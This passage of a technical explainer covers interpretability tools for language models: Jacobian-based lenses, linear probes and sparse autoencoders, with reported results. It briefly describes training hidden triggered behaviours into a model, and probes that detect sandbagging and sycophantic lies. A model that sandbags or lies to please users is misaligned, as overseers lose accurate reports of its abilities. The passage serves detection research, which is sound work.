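- context coherence, ρ_c: the length of the average of Kv over everything, divided by the average length within each context. It is 1 if every context responds in the same way.

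The denominators cancel when the three are multiplied, so

length of Jv = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c

The following made-up case has two contexts and two lags, and each effect is a single number.

| Direction | Effects in context 1 | Effects in context 2 | a | ρ_τ | ρ_c | Strength in the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of the text | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Part of speech | 3, −1 | 3, −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
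| Meaning depends on context | 4, 4 | −2, −2 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

The last direction has the largest effects, but the lens gives it half the weight it gives the topic. Lampinen and colleagues saw the direction for true and false answers reverse in some conversations, and the lens might underweight that direction in the same way.

The product doesn't include the variance of the states. Suppose one coordinate has a variance of 100 and later layers ignore it, while another has a variance of 0.01 and later layers multiply it by 5. The lens responds only to the second, which accounts for 0.01 per cent of the variance. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens selects can explain any share of the variance. The 10 per cent figure is therefore unsurprising, though the theory doesn't predict it.

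The formula follows from the definitions and would hold for any network, but whether language models have directions that score well on all three quantities must be tested. In the four open models, the leading directions of the J-lens matrix scored well on text that wasn't used for fitting. They were more coherent than random directions, and the scores fell steadily from the first direction to later ones. Directions from other standard methods showed much less order, although the directions of greatest variance also had surprisingly large effects.

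Ostrow and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on an artificial language governed by three hidden variables. In one version, the variables differed only in their probability of keeping the same value at each step, which was 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95. The J-lens ranked them from most to least persistent in every training run. When the variables changed at different speeds, the ranking followed lag coherence in all but one run at one of the two layers. When they differed in how much their meaning depended on context, the results were noisier but still in the predicted order.

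A lens that averages effects over later words should show the topic of a passage more readily than its grammar, which changes from word to word. To address this, Ostrow and colleagues propose the ω-J-lens, which weights the lags by a wave of frequency ω before averaging. This picks out effects that rise and fall at that rate. They tested its selectivity only on the artificial language.

### If states were Gaussian

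Yan and colleagues offer a different account based on Stein's lemma, which states that if a function's input is normally distributed, the function's average derivative equals the slope of its best linear fit. On this view, the J-lens approximates the best linear prediction of the final state averaged over the current and later positions.

The "Mars" switch shows why the lemma requires a normal distribution. When m was always 0 or 1, the average derivative was 0 and the regression slope was 1. Suppose instead that m is normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, the same as for an equal mix of zeros and ones, and that the switch is a very steep ramp. A few values of m then fall on the ramp, where the derivative is very large, and the average derivative and the regression slope are both 0.8.

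Ostrow and colleagues object that real states are far from normally distributed, with heavy tails and a few values much larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues account for this with an error term for non-normal states, and derive another for the curvature of the function. In Qwen3-8B, both errors are smaller in layers closer to the output, which they suggest explains the poor readouts in early layers.

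Another problem with the lemma is that it treats the final states as a function of one state alone. In a transformer they also depend on other positions, as in the example with "sport" and "basketball", so a regression picks up correlations that the Jacobian leaves out. If the J-lens were close to a regression, it would probably also skip ahead to answers more often than it does. The theory of Ostrow and colleagues therefore seems to describe better what the lens displays, while the work of Yan and colleagues is more useful for its finding that most position pairs can be dropped.

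### The J++-lens

Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey's J++-lens also filters the Jacobians, but by the kind of state they come from. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes it, the method sorts the states at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster, and adds up the eight matrices with a weight for each:

J⁺⁺ₗ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w₈J₈

The method chooses the weights so that the lens shows the middle step of questions whose intermediate steps are known, such as "heart" when a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. Clusters with incoherent readouts get small or negative weights. The method also changes the backward pass to stop noise from building up through the normalisations and MLPs. It still produces one matrix per layer, so reading a state takes no longer than before.

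The J++-lens brings back some of the training that the J-lens avoids. But its eight weights per layer can store little factual information, so it is much less able than the tuned lens to produce answers that don't come from the state being read.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* applied the lenses to a different kind of vector, the directions in which fine-tuning had changed a model's weights. The paper trained hidden behaviours into Qwen3.5-4B, such as bringing up whales when a prompt contains a trigger, and checked how high each lens ranked a word that names the behaviour. The J++-lens put such a word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings and beat the logit lens in all 12. The ordinary J-lens improved the typical rank across layers in 10 settings, but rarely improved the rank for all layers combined, because it raised the same unrelated tokens at many layers. Both lenses gave mixed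 results when applied to differences between the original and fine-tuned models' states.

*R-lens* presents another revision of the method. This version produces far fewer incoherent tokens in early layers, and its advantage over the J-lens grows with model size.

### A failed replication on GPT-2

An independent attempt to reproduce the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens on GPT-2 failed. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small version (124 million parameters) and at 22 of 23 in the medium version (355 million). The implementation appears sound, since setting J to the identity reproduced the logit lens exactly and the derivatives matched those measured by changing the states. Fitting on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions improved the J-lens's ranks in early layers about twentyfold, but it still did worse than the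 logit lens at every layer.

The main measure was how high each lens ranked the model's top prediction for the next token. The J-lens does badly on this even in Sonnet 4.5, where it recovers the most intermediate concepts. Losing on this measure in GPT-2 therefore doesn't contradict the original results.

A second measure, the probability each lens gave to the tokens one to five places ahead, is closer to the J-lens's purpose of capturing effects on later words. At layer 9 of the small model, the J-lens did poorly, giving the actual tokens roughly 3,000 to 8,000 times less probability than the logit lens did. But a lens can score well on this measure without revealing anything about the state, by predicting the commas and words like "the" that make up much of any text. In the same experiments, a version of J with 99 per cent of its entries set to zero beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers,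 even though it returned almost nothing but generic filler.

A fairer test would use prompts with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the text nor the answer, and would first check that the model can solve them. GPT-2 small may not be able to. The Anthropic researchers worked mainly with large models and don't know whether small ones have an equally rich J-space, a poorer one, or none. The GPT-2 results are a good reason not to assume that the lens works on a small model, but they don't show that it fails at its intended purpose.

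### What the lens can't name

Like the logit lens, the J-lens has no single entry for a concept that takes several tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", "blackmail" as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot", so the reader has to recognise the concept from these pieces. An abstract concept may be spread over so many tokens that none of them stands out.

The Anthropic researchers tried to work around this with a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write passages that lead up to it, and averaged the model's states at the end of those passages. They then subtracted the average for the other words and multiplied by the inverse covariance of the states. The template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, whereas the J-lens got much worse as words got longer. But the template lens sometimes skips ahead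 to the answer, as the tuned lens does. Its formula uses the regression side of Stein's lemma in place of the derivative, so this behavior is some evidence that the two sides differ in real models.

A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts relate to each other. A readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a state that represents a spider as having eight legs, eight spiders, or a question about legs next to an unrelated number. The model may well represent which concept plays which role, but the J-lens can't show this because it scores each word separately.

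Finally, some readouts make no sense. This is normal in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers and also happens at some positions in the middle layers, where most lists are legible. The cause could be noise from the averaging, a concept without a one-token name, or meaningful content that people fail to recognise. The Anthropic researchers haven't measured how often this happens, so there is no known error rate for lists that look meaningless or for lists that look meaningful by chance.

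## Testing for a chosen property with a trained probe

The lenses return lists of words, so they don't help much in finding out whether, for example, the state at "Paris" represents the city's latitude. A probe is a small classifier or regression that tests for one such property. Researchers train it on states for which they already know the right answer, then check its answers on new states.

### From labelled states to a verdict

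Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the state at the end of an athlete's name represents that the athlete plays basketball. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run a few thousand athletes' names through the model, and copy the state at the last token of each name at one layer.
2. Label each state 1 if the athlete plays basketball and 0 otherwise.
3. Hold back some of the names, and use the rest to fit a direction w and an offset b.
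4. Classify the held-out names, and count how often the result is right.

For a yes-or-no property, the usual probe is

probability of "yes" = sigmoid(w · h + b)

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Logistic regression looks for the w and b that give the correct labels a high probability, with a penalty on the squared length of w to discourage extreme weights.

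Only the probe's accuracy on the held-out names counts as evidence, because with 1,000 names and states of 4,096 numbers, some w will almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains a separate probe for every combination of layer and position, chooses the penalty strength using a second set of data, and runs the final test only once.

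A probe doesn't need a privileged basis, because it learns its own direction. A probe trained on a rotated copy of the model would learn the rotated weights Qw. These have the same length as w, so the penalty is the same, and the probe would classify every name as before.

### The difference of means

An even simpler method averages the states in each class and subtracts:

w = (average state for "yes") − (average state for "no")

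*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) calls this mass-mean probing. It found the method about as accurate as logistic regression at telling true statements from false ones, and the resulting directions had more effect on the model's output.

Difference of means and logistic regression can find different directions. Suppose truth adds t(1, 0) to a two-dimensional state, where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. An unrelated feature adds f(0.6, 0.8), where f varies widely but averages zero in both classes. The difference of means is (2, 0), which points exactly along the truth direction. But reading the state along (1, 0) gives t + 0.6f, so a true statement with f = −2 scores −0.2 and is classified as false. Logistic regression would settle near (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the unrelated feature, so the reading is 0.8t for any value of f.

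Logistic regression thus finds the better direction for reading, while the difference of means finds the direction along which the model stores truth. Multiplying the difference of means by the inverse covariance of the states within each class gives the reading direction. The difference of means also more easily picks up unrelated features. If f averaged 0.5 for true statements and −0.5 for false ones, the difference of means would be (2.6, 0.8), which includes some of the unrelated feature.

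### Places and dates in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used probes to test whether Llama 2 represents locations and dates. They collected six datasets, including 39,585 places around the world and 28,389 newspaper headlines, with coordinates or a date for each entry. They ran every entry through the model and saved the residual stream at its last token at every layer.

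Since coordinates and dates are numbers, they used ridge regression, which has an exact solution:

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Each row of A is a state, each row of Y holds the correct numbers, and λ sets the size of the penalty. R² measures the fit on held-out names. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

R² rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and it was higher for larger models. The first three numeric columns below give R² at 60 per cent of the model's depth. The nonlinear probe is a small network with 256 neurons.

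| Names | 7B model | 70B model | 70B, nonlinear probe | 70B, proximity error | Same, with whole blocks held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
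| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The nonlinear probe hardly improved on the linear one, which suggests that the information is represented linearly. Asking the model for the location before giving the name also made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name noticeably lowered the scores.

Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a probe might reach a high R² even if the model's states contained no map. If the states contained only a separate feature for each country, a probe could multiply each feature by that country's latitude and add up the results. The probe would then put every place at the centre of its country, using geography that came from its training labels.

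To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes leaving out a whole country, state, borough, century, decade or year, then tested them on the missing block. The last two columns of the table show the proximity error, which is the share of names whose predictions fall closer to the right answer for a given name than that name's own prediction does. When a country was left out, the error for world places more than doubled but stayed well below 0.5, the error from guessing. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong place. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own, and noted that a hierarchy of regional features could produce the same result.

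### What later work made of the map

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reproduced the scores for Llama 2 7B and then ran the same regressions on static word embeddings. These give each word one fixed vector based on the words it appears with, so no network processes the name. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, compared with 0.87 and 0.78 for Llama 2 7B. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries reached 0.79 and 0.80, but these have an advantage because someone has already identified which place or person the name refers to.

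Most of Llama's lead came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Simply assigning each place the average position for its country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any probe's score. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true position was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, though still well above the 0.06 and 0.05 for one set of word vectors. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, Llama's predictions were worse than always predicting the average. That test is harsh, because a regression fitted without any places in the Americas must extrapolate to longitudes far outside its training data.

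Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asks how much a probe adds to what the spelling of a name gives away. Counts of letter sequences alone predict world coordinates with an R² of 0.61, which Garg calls the floor. With 1 as the ceiling, the 70B model's share of the remaining room is

(0.911 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.77

The floor for New York City is 0.33, with a confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. The published scores of 0.22 to 0.36 fall within or below that interval, so they give no evidence of a map of the city. Many of the names contain boroughs or street numbers.

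Llama 2's states therefore hold a good deal of information about where a place is, more than the spelling or words of its name provide. There is much weaker evidence that the states encode a continuous map rather than only each place's country and region. Barenholtz tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters, and larger models might order places within a country better.

### When the probe learns the task itself

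To measure how much a probe can learn from its training labels alone, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on random labels as well as real ones. Their real task was to read a word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags at random, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb. A probe can only memorise such labels. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

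- linear probe: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0
- nonlinear probe with 1,000 hidden units: 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

The nonlinear probe was 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but could memorise nearly all the random tags, so its accuracy of 97.3 is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting it to 10 hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Part-of-speech accuracy was slightly higher at ELMo's first layer than at its second, but selectivity was lower (26.0 compared with 31.4), perhaps because the word is easier to identify from the first layer.

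A linear probe can miss information that a nonlinear one finds, so the most selective probe isn't always the best choice. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. For one model in its high-effort reasoning mode, the AUC was 0.64 with a linear probe and 0.76 with a nonlinear one.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a probe's success on random control labels depends only on the probe. States usually contain the identity of the word, which makes it easy for a probe to learn a list of words and their tags, so low selectivity is partly due to the state. It therefore helps to choose control labels that test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with probes that predict whether copying in a state from a model's written reasoning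 will recover the right answer. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might only be detecting position. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that knowing the position gives the real probes no advantage over the control. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

Even a linear probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. A wide network with random weights computes so many functions of its input that some weighted sum of them will match almost any smooth property. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) showed this in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* with a simulation based on two hidden numbers. Once the random network had about 100 units, a linear probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly. The reverse regression, which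 predicts the network's features from the two numbers, gave an R² of about 0.2 for the random network and 0.99 for one trained with a strong penalty on its weights.

The reverse test suits a network with only two things to represent. A language model's state contains thousands of features, so a low reverse score for any one of them would be normal. Comparing the model with an untrained copy is useful in more cases. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a linear readout recovered the coordinates of Manhattan's street intersections with an R² of 0.988 from the trained model and 0.534 from a randomly initialised one, so the readout could explain more than half the variance before the model had learned anything.

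### Counting bits instead of errors

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure both how accurate the probe becomes and how much effort it takes to learn the labels. In their setup, two hypothetical people have the states, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits a small first batch without compression. Both people then train the same probe on that batch, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process until all the labels have been sent.

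Encoding a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives that label, so it takes 0.15 bits when p is 0.9 and 3.3 bits when p is 0.1. The total for all the labels is small only if the probe predicts well after seeing few examples, which is easier when the states have a clear structure that matches the labels.

Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. At ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5 per cent for the real tags and 91.9 per cent for the random ones, but the messages took 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. At layer 0, before the network had processed any context, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3 against 93.7 per cent), probably because each word has one random tag but can have several real parts of speech. The real tags still took fewer kilobits, 173 against 302.

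Description length needs less tuning than selectivity because it gives similar results for probes of different sizes. But it doesn't show whether a probe relies on the chosen property or a correlated one, since a correlated property that predicts the labels will compress them equally well.

### Correlated properties

A probe may respond to something that correlates with the chosen property in the training data. Two datasets from *The Geometry of Truth* contain statements comparing the sizes of numbers, and Garg predicted whether these statements were true with 97 to 99 per cent accuracy from their wording alone. Garg also examined probes that read a user's age, gender, education and economic status from a chat model's states. The probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time, but a classifier given only the text of the conversation reached 92 to 98 per cent. The conversations had been written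 to reveal these attributes, so the result doesn't show whether the model represents them.

The same problem affects claims about inner states. Barenholtz found that averaged word vectors separate descriptions of pain from matched controls with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88. Directions found in 25 language models do better, with AUCs of 0.91 to 1.00, but vocabulary alone is enough for much of the separation.

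Testing a probe on matched pairs can reveal that it relies on a shortcut. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) studies probes that detect harmful requests. Their AUC was 0.996 to 0.999 on ordinary test data, but fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on 70 pairs of closely matched harmful and harmless requests. With the alarm threshold unchanged, the probes flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

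### Transfer to new data

A probe that relies on a shortcut should fail on data where the shortcut no longer works. Garg found good evidence that probes for truth can pass this test. A classifier trained on the wording of number comparisons did no better than chance on statements about Spanish translations, but probes trained on the model's states for those comparisons classified the translation statements with 97 per cent accuracy.

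Other tests went less well. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven datasets to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. The probes transferred between sets of general knowledge questions, but mostly failed to transfer between those sets and biology or mathematics questions. Training on six of the datasets didn't solve the problem of transfer to the seventh.

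The title's claim that the directions are orthogonal is too strong. Azizian and colleagues count cosines below 0.5 as near-orthogonal, but two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.017. They also report that probes restricted to a few coordinates use almost entirely different coordinates for different tasks, but rotating the axes could change which coordinates the probes select. The probes' failures to transfer between tasks are better evidence than either comparison.

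*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes for five kinds of truth, such as scientific facts and facts within fiction, had AUCs above 0.95 on their own kind and transferred well to the others. But their AUCs were only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them. So a probe trained on only some of the data can miss a shared direction that does exist, which is also consistent with what Azizian and colleagues found.

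Ying and colleagues could predict transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) from a version of cosine similarity that takes account of how the test states vary:

wₐᵀ Σ w_b / √(wₐᵀ Σ wₐ × w_bᵀ Σ w_b)

Here Σ is the covariance of the test states, and wₐ and w_b are the weights of the two probes. The ordinary cosine reached only 0.56, because it also counts differences along directions in which the states barely vary. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so its success isn't surprising. It requires a probe trained on the new data, so it is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them beforehand.

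*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) also found useful information that an ordinary probe missed. It trained probes on one dataset but used labelled examples from another to choose which components of the states the probes used. This raised the AUC by 0.22 on reports about insider trading and by 0.23 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. The gain shows that the original data could support a better probe, but choosing the components this way required labels from the new setting.

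How well a probe transfers can vary even within one study. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trains detectors for unsupported statements on one benchmark and tests them on another. Their AUC was 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering but 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries, even though the training data included summaries. Probes for grammaticality transfer better. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), probes trained on one grammatical phenomenon usually worked on others, and training on the same phenomenon improved accuracy by an average of only 6.64 per cent at the end of the sentence. Probes can also perform poorly on long texts and multi-turn conversations, as those in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) do.

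Changing the model can also make a probe less accurate. When Ying and colleagues tested probes for the other kinds of truth on sycophantic lies, the AUC was 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version. A team that relies on a probe would need to retest it after training the model further, using examples of the failures the team most wants to catch.

### One question at a time

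A probe that passes all these tests may still find information that the model never uses, as happened with the nesting depth of brackets. Determining whether the model uses the information requires an intervention. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) decoded spatial relations with an R² of up to 0.40 but found them only weakly integrated into the model's decisions.

A probe's main limit is that it tests only for the property it was trained on. A probe for basketball, applied to the state at "Jordan", gives a score for basketball but no information about surnames, countries or anything else the state may represent. Training thousands of probes would cover more properties, but someone would have to think of each one and collect labels for it.

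The choice of property to probe for also affects what a result seems to show, as it did with the discs in the Othello model. Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes to predict latitude and longitude, but they suspected that the model represents a place by its nearness to reference points at several scales. A regression on coordinates would score well in that case too.

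## Splitting a state into learned features

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns thousands of directions from the states and describes each state as a sum of a few of them, so it can find features that nobody thought to look for. But without labels there are no right answers to check against, so it is hard to tell whether the directions are features the model uses or just a convenient way to summarise its states.

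### Encoder and decoder

An SAE is a small network with two parts:

f = activation(W_enc h + b_enc)

h ≈ W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns the state h into a much longer list f. The entries of f, known as latents, are never negative and mostly zero. The decoder has one direction for each latent, a column of W_dec. It rebuilds the state by multiplying each direction by its latent and adding the results. Researchers call the set of directions a dictionary.

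Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty:

‖h − (W_dec f + b_dec)‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

A larger λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. Each direction must have length one, because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

The penalty also weakens latents that should be active. If a state is exactly 5 times one direction, the strength f that minimises (5 − f)² + λf is 5 − λ/2 instead of 5. Newer designs avoid this by controlling which latents are active. TopK keeps the k highest scores in each state, and BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a whole batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, sets scores below it to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

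For example, a dictionary might have three directions in two dimensions: (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). The state (3, 4) is 5 × (0.6, 0.8), but its dot products with the three directions are 3, 5 and 1.4, because the second direction is not perpendicular to the other two. A threshold of 3.5 turns these scores into 0, 5 and 0, and the decoder then rebuilds (3, 4) exactly.

### Reading one token

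Few researchers need to train an SAE themselves. The model page *gemma scope 2 4b it* describes a public collection that covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, worked with an earlier collection, Gemma Scope. One of its dictionaries has about 131,000 latents for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Reading a token with it takes four steps:

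1. Run the text through the model and copy the state at the token, which has 3,584 numbers.
2. Multiply the state by W_enc and add b_enc, which gives about 131,000 scores.
3. Set every score below its latent's threshold to zero. On average, 114 latents remain active.
4. Sort these by strength and look up their labels.

Latent 122774, for instance, responds to the phrase "living room". Kantamneni and colleagues used its activation at the last token of a text to detect whether the phrase had appeared, with an AUC of 0.99.

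The website Neuronpedia publishes labels for the latents in many dictionaries. In a dictionary for layer 2 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 4417 is labeled "instances of the word 'example'". That dictionary has 16,384 latents, and an average of 141 are active at once, so a full reading of a single token is typically a list of well over a hundred such labels.

### Where the labels come from

A language model usually writes a latent's label after seeing the texts that activate the latent most. One latent in Google DeepMind (2024) seems to respond to idioms. For example, it is active on "nail" in "hit the nail on the head" and on "socks" in "knock people's socks off".

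Researchers score a label by how accurately a second language model can use it to predict which new texts will activate the latent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gave the labelling model up to 15 texts per latent, then tested the label on 50 texts that activated the latent and 50 random ones. For a standard BatchTopK dictionary, the predictions were right 90 per cent of the time.

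Individual labels can still be badly wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that picked out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A label can also be too broad. When they translated the "living room" texts into French, the AUC of latent 122774 fell from 0.99 to 0.64, and the latent wasn't active on the French phrase. It detects an English expression, but someone who saw only its label, "mentions of living rooms", might think it detects the concept in any language.

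### What the reconstruction leaves out

Reading a state in this way assumes that it is a sum of features, that only a few are active at once, and that each has a single direction. If these assumptions held and the dictionary were large enough, the reconstruction should be nearly perfect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries of different sizes on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The last column below shows how well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the state. A score of 0 means it predicts as badly as when the state is replaced with zeros, and 1 means it predicts as well as with the original state.

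| Latents | Average number active | Squared error | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 0.915 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 0.955 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 0.971 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 0.978 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.980 |

Going from 768 to 3,072 latents cut the error by 31 per cent, but going from 12,288 to 49,152 cut it by only 17 per cent.

Some of the error comes from features that a small dictionary lacks. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 latents has a latent for "make sure", but the dictionary with 768 has nothing similar. On texts that activate this latent, the smaller dictionary's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29.

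Even a much larger dictionary might not remove the rest of the error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits the error into a part that a linear function of the state can predict and a part that it can't. A new SAE trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed it poorly, and its features were less interpretable, which suggests that this part contains fewer unlearned features than the predictable part.

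### Splitting, absorption and combination

A larger dictionary also changes the features that a smaller one had already found. Leask and colleagues recount an earlier case in which a larger dictionary split a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measures splitting in Gemma Scope with probes for a word's first letter. For the letter L, a probe using the best two latents did much better than one using only the best, so the dictionary had divided "starts with L" between two latents. For N, adding a second latent hardly helped.

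Absorption is a more serious problem for reading a state, because it leaves a feature off the list even though the state contains it. Suppose the state at "lion" contains two perpendicular directions, each of strength 1, for "starts with L" and "lion". Using two separate latents gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent that points halfway between them can rebuild the same state with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Training therefore favours the combined latent, and the "starts with L" latent stays at zero on "lion" even if it is active on most other words that start with L. *A is for Absorption* found that this happened more in wider and sparser dictionaries.

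The same pressure can merge unrelated features. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one.

To test whether this happens in practice, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It rebuilt each direction from an average of four of its own 2,304 latents. The direction for Albert Einstein, for instance, split into science, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the original latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. However, the second SAE explained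 only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein direction may contain something beyond these parts.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of basic features, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. If one dictionary has a feature for "Einstein" and another has separate features for "scientist" and "German", a reader needn't decide which dictionary is correct.

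### Changing the random seed

Two SAEs of the same size can also learn different features, even when they are trained on the same states and differ only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B and found that only 30 per cent of latents had a counterpart under another seed. The problem also appeared in other layers and models. TopK SAEs varied more from seed to seed than those trained with the older L1 penalty.

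The share of stable latents depends heavily on how many can be active at once. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it was about 64 per cent when 64 latents could be active, 56 per cent with 128, and almost zero with 256. Six statistics from a single training run predicted which latents were stable, with an AUC of 0.87, so a researcher can roughly estimate a latent's stability without training another SAE.

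The unstable latents matter less than their number suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs across seeds, models and layers in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Stable latents contributed most of the information needed to rebuild the states and preserve the model's predictions, while unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. The unstable latents also fell within much the same subspaces across seeds. This would happen if the SAEs found the same plane, which is a property of the states, but represented it with different pairs of axes depending on the seed.

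### Artificial features and random dictionaries

Agreement between seeds doesn't show that the features are right, since every run could make the same mistake. Korznikov and colleagues therefore built artificial states from known features. They placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made an average of 20 active at once. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and set the number active to match.

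When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK dictionary explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine above 0.8 with it. JumpReLU and a third design did about as badly, while TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them the most common features.

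This test is hard because, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, random overlaps add a typical error of √20/√100, or about 0.45, to a reading of strength 1. But TopK succeeded when the features were equally common, which shows that the states contained enough information and that explained variance is a poor guide to whether an SAE has found it.

The right features in a real model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normally trained SAEs with SAEs whose training they restricted. One version kept the decoder directions at their random starting values, and another did the same for the encoder. A "soft-frozen" version let the decoder directions move but kept their cosine similarity to their starting values at 0.8 or above. The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using JumpReLU SAEs for explained variance and BatchTopK SAEs for the other tests.

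| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of predictions from labels | 0.90 | 0.88 | not given | above 0.7 for about 30% of latents |
| Detecting a concept with one latent (accuracy) | 0.70 | not given | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

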